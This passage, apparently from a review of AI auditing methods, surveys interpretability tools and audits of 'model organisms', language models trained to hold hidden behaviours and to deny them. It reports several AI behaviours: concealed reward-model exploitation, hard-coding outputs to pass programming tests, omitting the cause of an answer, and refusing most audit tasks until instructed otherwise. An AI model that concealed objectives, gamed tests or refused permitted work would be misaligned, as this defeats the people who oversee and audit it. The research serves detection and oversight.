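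*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether the drop in probability could separate claims by their source. On six models, leave-one-out scores ranked a random pair of claims correctly 54% to 67% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Removing all the documents at once did somewhat better, at 62% to 75%. ContextCite got 51% on the only model the paper reports for it, even with 64 random removals per claim. The paper's explanation is that the model can often produce the same claim from another document or from memory.

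The text of an answer also doesn't reveal its source. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that a model can reproduce a retrieved document's content entirely from memory. They compare the model's activations with and without the document, which requires white-box access. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a classifier on activations instead. In tests that paired known facts with irrelevant passages, the classifier attributed 92% of the answers to memory. When both memory and the passage contained the answer, it attributed 87% to the passage, but these attributions are harder to check because either source could have produced the answer.

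In a long conversation, the text that influenced an answer may have come from an earlier tool result. *Tokengeist* traces each important piece of text back to the pieces that influenced it, much as a lender can attribute a score to the inputs behind it. This improved ContextCite's results on every measure for all four models tested.

### Copying one task at a time

A readable surrogate works when a few variables determine most of the output, but no small set of variables covers everything a language model does. To copy the model's answers about capital cities, tax law, Python and Korean history, a surrogate would have to contain the information behind those answers. No sample could show that the copy was accurate on every prompt either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten tokens.

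On a narrow task, the auditor can choose the variables. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) has a language model act as a recruiter, using data from a European freelance marketplace. It adapts an experiment that labour economists use on human recruiters, and estimates how much each candidate attribute changes the model's evaluation. The resulting weights are a surrogate for the model as a recruiter in that marketplace.

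Such a copy may be accurate for only one way of asking the model. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) gave four language models 210 résumés and 14 job descriptions, and asked for judgments in six formats, including yes-or-no decisions, scores, rankings and choices between two candidates. When the model had to choose between two candidates, swapping the order of their résumés significantly changed which one it chose. A surrogate whose only inputs are the candidates' qualifications cannot represent this effect. The auditor would have to add the order as an input, and test the surrogate again if the employer switched from comparing pairs to scoring candidates.

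Auditors can also use rules to approximate a language model's behavior on a narrow task. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracts rules from language models that judge whether text is harmful. Each rule bases a verdict on one concept being present, despite others. In one set of results on seven data sets, the rules agreed with the judge on 71% to 98% of cases, compared with 22% to 71% for an earlier method. The 98% was on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where a single rule that called everything harmful might also do well.

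### Many concepts in the same neurons

An auditor with white-box access could try to copy the model's internal steps instead of its answers. This would be easy to start in the loan pipeline, because the fraud score and the override are separate parts with known functions. A language model has parts too. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons then processes the activations at each token. But most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.

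One proposed reason is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Two neurons, for example, can represent three concepts with the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron is active for all three, so its value alone does not identify the concept. The arrangement works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, because if all three do, the activations add up to zero.

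Sparse autoencoders try to recover the concepts. They rewrite an activation x as

x = Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ + error

where each dⱼ is a direction that the autoencoder has learned and fⱼ(x) is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises both the error and the number of active features, so only a few of the many thousands in the dictionary are active at once. A person or another language model then labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that predicts a feature's activity on one set of texts may fail on others.

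The features may also have little control over the output. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on GPT-2, an early language model, by copying five features from one prompt into another to change which verb the model rated more likely. This worked in none of 512 cases with a standard autoencoder, and in 9% and 7% of cases with two modified ones. The edit did not change the error term or the other features, so some of the information about the verb may have been there.

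Training a second autoencoder on the same model can produce different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each feature would reappear in a separately trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. As a group, they often covered the same space in both autoencoders but divided it into different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also finds that two autoencoders can behave alike without having the same features. An auditor who reports that a model "has a feature for deception" should therefore check whether a second autoencoder also produces it.

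### A replacement network

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used features of this kind to build a surrogate for a whole language model. The surrogate keeps the model's attention layers but replaces its blocks of neurons with a transcoder, a network that approximates each block's output using sparse features. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can write to every later layer. The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features.

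With these replacements, the surrogate's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out prompts on which the original model was more than 80% confident, so the rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. It is still too low for the surrogate to stand in for the model.

To study a single prompt, researchers add the transcoder's errors back at every step and fix the attention at its original values. The corrected surrogate then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. This fidelity is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the surrogate reaches the output in the same way as the model.

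The researchers then draw a graph in which each link shows how much one feature contributes to another. In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Separate paths ran from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to a feature for "DAG". "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it affects where the model's attention goes, which their method doesn't explain. The errors are also nodes in the graph, but nothing leads into them, so a path traced back from the output ends if it reaches one.

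Making a typical graph readable means removing about nine-tenths of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes may still remain. Ameisen and colleagues checked the important paths by changing a feature in the original model and comparing the effect with the graph's prediction. The effects generally matched the predictions, with some deviations.

*Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how such a graph could mislead. Suppose a model computes A from its input, B from A, and its answer from B. Because transcoder features can write directly to later layers, the surrogate may connect the input to the answer in one step and skip B. The training penalty encourages this shortcut because it can require fewer active features. The post demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose computation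 is known, but offers only preliminary evidence from real language models.

### Rules from internal features

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes features as if-then rules. It covers features from the attention heads of GPT-2 small, the units that move information between tokens, and identifies three kinds of rule.

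- A skip-gram rule promotes an output when two patterns appear in order. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule suppresses an output. "Montreal" followed by "speaks" makes "English" less likely.
- A counting rule depends on how often one pattern appears compared with another.

The method uses the weights to calculate how strongly each earlier feature promotes the output feature, and how strongly each later feature attends to that earlier feature. It ranks the 10,000 strongest pairs and predicts that the output feature will be active whenever one of the top pairs appears in the text.

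About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the features well, though accuracy fell in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activated a feature most with texts that did not activate it at all, leaving out the weaker activations in between. More than a quarter of the features also had an absence rule, which describes when a feature is suppressed. People rarely notice these rules when they label a feature from the texts that activate it, because those texts don't include the suppressed cases.

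The number of rules is a bigger obstacle. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each. At 100 rules per feature, that sample alone would need over a million rules, and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards.

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) limits the problem to one task. Its method first fits rules that predict when the model succeeds, using readable properties of the prompt and the answer. It then looks for neurons that matter to those cases and fits separate rules for when each neuron affects the outcome. This gives an auditor a short list, but the list applies only to the task and the properties chosen at the start.

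### Training a second model to read activations

Another approach is to train a language model to describe activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models that take activations and a question and return an answer. An auditor could collect activations while a model reads a film review, then ask the oracle whether the review is positive. The software inserts each activation v into the oracle at a placeholder token, whose own activation is h:

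h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The division removes v's original size, so activations from different sources have a comparable effect. The oracles were trained on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions a model had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted the words before or after the activations.

An oracle's correct answer may not show that the original model had worked anything out. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that text, as any reader could. The question can also suggest an answer.

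A natural-language autoencoder describes a model's activations without needing a question about them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together at Anthropic. The first copy turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the second rebuilds the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. In the finished versions, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the originals (equivalent to R²).

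Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, completed a rhyme about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "a starving rabbit". The autoencoder's text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout that text, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's activations, the model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The text therefore reflected something that influenced the rhyme.

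The texts also contain many false statements. One text for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general topic were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

Rewarding reconstruction does little to prevent such errors, because a text can identify an activation without being accurate. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a scoring model ranked the true text above texts about other activations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the true text above copies with one to four falsified claims only 56% to 64% of the time.

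Researchers disagree about whether more training makes false claims more common in these texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat in Claude models. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased even as the texts became more useful for predicting behaviour, and proposed a different training signal to limit them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the texts substantially more accurate by adding a reward for true claims in a short final phase of training. When they used the reward throughout training, the texts became vague.

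The autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, which limits how much of a transcript an auditor can examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Reasons the model gives

The easiest way to explain a language model's answer is to ask the model for its reasons. The model generates this explanation by the same process of predicting tokens that produced the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reasons are what caused the answer.

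In one test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and the system's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. The behaviour depended on small details of the set-up and did not recur on the public version of the service, so the test shows only that a response can omit the input that determined it.

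A model may also be unable to report information that its activations contain. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when given an autoencoder's descriptions of its activations than when given the original text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better when given the text alone, so this gap may shrink as models improve.

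An auditor can test a stated reason by turning it into a prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this automatically. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min) and said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" may have misled the model, in which case renaming them should remove the error. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 replies with the original names, but in only one with the names "a" and "b".

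Such an investigation costs about $1 to $2 and needs only query access. A language model's stated reason for declining a loan is useful because it suggests which counterfactual edit to try.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models got better at this, even on kinds of prompt absent from training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and mixed results.

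### Are the internals becoming readable?

The case that large language models are becoming readable rests on findings that other evidence later confirmed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the autoencoder's texts mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was changed to "champagne". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated replies, and found such examples in the data. Circuit tracing is also now used by researchers other than its inventors. Neuronpedia, a platform for this kind of research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

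Karvonen and colleagues' tests of prompt edits are the strongest evidence on the other side. They asked a language model to predict which edits would change another model's behaviour, and let it consult activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders. None of the three improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. This held for two audited models and three families of predictor. The autoencoder texts usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

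The negative result applies to reading activations. The test did not let the predictor change them, so it does not show how much an auditor could learn by doing so. It also left out circuit tracing, which is designed to show causes. The test used ordinary behaviour, and these tools have done better in some tests where researchers had trained a model to hide something.

For now, activations seem to reveal what information a model has available more reliably than how it uses that information. An auditor can act on a surprising feature or sentence because they can confirm it by editing the prompt or searching the training data. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, because the concept may have no feature of its own or the auditor may have read the wrong 50 tokens.

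## Do audits of language models find what is hidden in them?

When an audit of a language model finds nothing, we can't tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers therefore train a model to behave in a known, unwanted way, usually also train it to deny this, and then measure how often an auditor discovers the behavior. They call such models "model organisms". Liu and Yang tested audits of stroke models in a similar way, but a stroke model can't learn to mislead the person questioning it.

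### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a language model without telling them what was wrong with it. The researchers had trained the model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it did so. A reward model replaces human raters during a late stage of training. It scores the language model's replies, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common. Its scores can be biased, for example in favor of recipes that contain chocolate.

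*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same three stages of training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model.

1. The model read artificial documents that described 52 biases of reward models.
2. Further training on conversations made the model more likely to exploit the biases. The researchers left five biases out of this stage, and the model learned to exploit those as well, although it had only read about them.
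3. An automated interrogator tried to make the model reveal its objective, and more training taught the model to keep it hidden.

Three of the four teams in the original game found the objective. They had access to the model and its training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The game therefore can't separate the value of seeing a model's internals from the value of reading its training data. It is also weak evidence of how well querying alone works, because only one team had to rely on it.

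### What the training data contributed

The training documents described the problem in plain English, so a team that noticed chocolate in an odd recipe could search them for "chocolate", find a description of that bias, and then read about the others. Few auditors of decision systems get such direct evidence. Journalists found a reason in Rotterdam's training records to distrust the welfare model's treatment of young people, but none of the records described what the model had learned about them.

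Marks and colleagues had also trained one of their white-box tools, a sparse autoencoder, on the artificial documents, so its features were more likely to include the concepts in them. For the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used an off-the-shelf autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents. They looked at the 20 features most active when the model began its replies, and one of these was also active wherever the model exploited a bias. It responded to unnecessary decimal points, film recommendations and country populations given in brackets.

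In the original Llama model, that feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. An auditor who saw it active on a film recommendation would have had little idea what it meant. It was also active on the training documents about biases. That would have explained the pattern, but only to someone who had the documents. The researchers did not run a new game, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

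Querying the original model could also reveal information about its biases. Marks and colleagues found such information in 1.2% of samples when they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and in 11.4% when they had it complete a text about an assistant with strange habits. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples of the first kind or 25 of the second for a 95% chance of getting at least one that contains such information. Neither method worked on the replicated model after its final stage of training.

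### Fifty-six models that would not confess

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools by replacing the human teams with a language model that could repeat an investigation many times. The models it investigated were 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who were wrong, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

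Four models learned each behaviour, two from documents describing it and two from conversations demonstrating it. One model in each pair was then trained to conceal the behaviour, using examples of evasive replies. The other was trained using evasive replies marked as good and confessions marked as bad, which worked better. Sheshadri and colleagues found that before concealment training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of prompts and the conversation-trained models on 9%. The second method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

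The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In all 13 configurations it could hold an ordinary conversation with the audited model, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the hidden behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per audited model. The table gives the success rates for nine of the configurations.

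| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's reply must begin with | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, with the investigator writing the prompts itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
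| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best configurations, another language model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the replies at once. These tools need only query access, but that access must include control over the exact text the audited model receives, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer.

The model that flattered Anthropic researchers behaved normally with everyone else, so the investigator rarely saw anything unusual in conversation. When a tool made the model write user messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated users from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on a version trained on conversations. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

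### When white-box tools helped

AuditBench included five white-box tools. Two were steering methods, which shift the model's activations. The others were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. The table compares the five tools' average success rate with that of ordinary conversation.

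| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned concealment | Effect of the white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Evasive replies only | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Evasive replies only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Evasive replies and confessions | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Evasive replies and confessions | Down 3.8 points |

White-box tools clearly helped in only one group of 14 models, and query tools did far better there. Giving the models varied texts to continue succeeded in 86.6% of runs on that group. The researchers had used 12 of the 56 models to develop their tools, including six of the 14 in this group. This could have raised the scores of both kinds of tool.

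The same qualification applies to the best example of a sparse autoencoder helping the investigator. One of the 12 development models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, which the investigator detected in only one of 16 runs without extra tools. It succeeded in eight runs when given a list of active features, several of which concerned regulation and government. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two query tools.

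The gap between document-trained and conversation-trained models appears with newer methods too. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates the main direction in which the extra training changed a model's weights. This greatly improved audits of the document-trained models in AuditBench, but results on the conversation-trained models stayed near the baseline. A method that compares output probabilities and needs no access to weights did equally well.

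### Useful evidence, wrong conclusion

Some tools produced good evidence that did not improve the investigator's conclusions. To measure this, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator, by asking a language model whether the tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour.

Part of the problem was that the investigator ignored the tools. It never called the basic text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could choose the opening words of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

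Other tools distracted the investigator from better methods. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often as without the tool, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. It found a model's excessive concern for animals in 37 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 60 when it had only conversation. Steering a model towards honesty often made the model admit to faults it did not have, which the investigator then pursued.

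The investigator also misread directly relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this accurately, but the investigator reported that the model was trying to please the user.

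A stronger investigator might have made fewer of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as such investigators improve. Human auditors might also use the same evidence differently. The rankings are therefore better evidence of what this investigator could do with a tool than of how much information the tool contains.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues' system for testing explanations, looks for surprising behaviour that developers did not deliberately plant. It starts with prompts taken mostly from real conversations and collects 30 replies to each. A language model reads the replies, picks out unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to find the cause. In the earlier example, renaming two code parameters removed Gemma's mistake about the range of a function. Further edits supported the explanation that misleading names caused the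 mistake, since "upper" and "lower" produced the same error while "multiplier" and "offset" prevented it.

Karvonen and colleagues also used these experiments to test tools that read activations. They turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by 15 or less. Removing vague, confounded and irreproducible cases left 1,294 claims about Gemma. A language model read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true, with or without help from one of the tools. The table shows how often the model gave a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one.

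| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.9% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 78.4% | 65.4% | 74.6% |

These predictors were much stronger than the investigator in AuditBench, so a weak reader can't fully explain the lack of improvement. The tools changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of the claims, mostly to "this edit will make no difference", so the predictors weren't simply ignoring them. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not.

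In one case, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming service, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default value of an unrelated tool, and Gemma stopped choosing it when the researchers changed that value. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's texts often mentioned famous streamers. Given these texts, the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect, although it had answered correctly when given only the conversation.

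### Planted and natural behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues think these tools do better on planted behaviour because narrow training leaves something in the activations that is unrelated to the conversation. For example, if researchers train a model to give clues about a secret word without saying it, an auditor can read the activations as the model starts to reply and look for concepts that don't appear in the prompt. That would not have helped with the Twitch example, because the cause was in the prompt and the auditor needed to know which of the many things there had affected the reply.

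This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also set different tasks. AuditBench's investigator had to discover an unknown behaviour and could test its ideas with more prompts, whereas CHIVE's predictors knew the behaviour and had to judge a possible cause without running anything. Neither study tried both tasks on both kinds of behaviour. AuditBench is also only modest evidence that activation tools work well on planted behaviour, since they clearly helped in just one of its four groups.

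The way researchers plant a behaviour can change an audit's result even when the behaviour stays the same. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models with about a billion weights. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The success of the white-box tools still varied widely between methods. The most realistic method, which worked the habit into the data from the model's original training instead of adding a separate stage at the end, often made the habit harder to find. Training a new model on the replies of one that already had the habit often had the same effect.

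These results suggest that many published tests are too easy, but planting a behaviour carelessly can also make it harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. Training them to answer only "yes" or "no" had damaged their ability to hold a conversation, and some gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. Wang and colleagues retrained them by a gentler method. The logit lens tended to improve most at revealing the rules in the models that recovered most of their general ability. A planted behaviour can therefore make an auditing tool look better or worse than on a model in ordinary use.

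### Is prediction too narrow a test?

An auditor who can send prompts to a model can test an edit instead of predicting its effect, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. They had to bar the predictors from editing prompts or steering activations, since either would have come close to revealing the answer. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without a trial, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

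They defend the test as practice for questions that a clean edit can't answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. Developers already use activation tools for such questions, and there is less reason to trust the answers if the tools don't help when the answer is known. This argument seems right for tools used to decide between explanations, but a poor result matters less for a tool that gives an auditor ideas to test by other means. *AuditBench* allowed this combination, and the white-box tools still did worse than varied prompts.

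Auditors may not need activation tools to come up with ideas either. Karvonen and colleagues described to two older Claude models the four odd behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with a natural-language autoencoder, including replies in Russian to English prompts. They asked each model for five possible causes of each behaviour, ten times. For every behaviour and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, the Russian replies are weaker evidence for the autoencoder than they first appeared, because a language model could have suggested bad training data without it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites Karvonen and colleagues' result and treats how to make activation tools useful to automated auditors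 as an open question.

### Compared with audits of decision systems

Audits of decision systems have several advantages over audits of language models, even when the same kind of language model does the auditing. The table compares the planted-fault tests on clinical models with the three studies of language models.

| | Clinical prediction models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A short list of named facts about a patient | Any text, including instructions and retrieved documents |
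| Range of cases | Each input has a known range, which the auditor can cover | No practical limit |
| What counts as a fault | A measurable change in the predicted risk | A tendency described in words, which people may not agree is a fault |
| How to confirm it | Run the model on patients who fit the report | Repeat the prompt and an edited version many times, and have someone judge the replies |
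| What white-box access added | Nothing measurable once the auditor could calculate | A gain on one of four groups in AuditBench, and none in CHIVE |
| What counted as success | The report matched the planted fault, and a program checked the other reports | A team named the objective, one of ten guesses was right, or a prediction about an edit came true |

White-box access added little for both the clinical networks and the language models, but for different reasons. The auditor could learn nearly everything about the clinical networks from their outputs. No set of prompts comes close to covering a language model's behaviour, so its internals could in principle reveal much more. Either the tools tested so far have recovered little of this extra information, or the auditors have not known how to use it.

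The difference in checking faults is also one of degree. A program can measure departures from a standard once someone has set it. In an earlier study of clinical networks, Liu and Yang asked GPT-6 Astra to find patients whose predicted risk was lower than their other characteristics implied. It often refused because it had not been told how those characteristics should combine. It declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks for this or similar reasons. When a new instruction told it to choose a reasonable standard and state its choice, it declined none of 24.

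People may agree that a language model behaves in a certain way and still disagree about whether the behaviour is a fault. One of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench is flattery that is "sensible and appropriate". Another is withholding information from users who might harm animals, which some people would want a model to do. The researchers could count finding either behaviour as a success because they had planted both. In an ordinary audit, the developer could accept the finding and reply that the model was working as intended.

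The measures of success also differ in how they count mistakes. A run in AuditBench can succeed with one correct guess and nine wrong ones, and every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour. Its success rates therefore don't show how often the investigator would report a problem in a model without one. For the stroke models, Liu and Yang included eight clean copies, and the auditor reported problems in nearly all of them. AuditBench would need a similar group of models, though some of the reports could be true because a language model without a planted behaviour may still have faults of its own.

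An auditor can avoid some of these difficulties by restricting a language model to a narrow task. Wang and colleagues trained models to answer medical questions with one of three biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. They measured each bias by giving the model pairs of cases that differed only in the relevant detail about the patient and counting how often it chose the biased answer. The questions were multiple choice, so nobody had to interpret the answers. The same test would work on a language model that approves or declines loans, provided the auditor knows which details to change.
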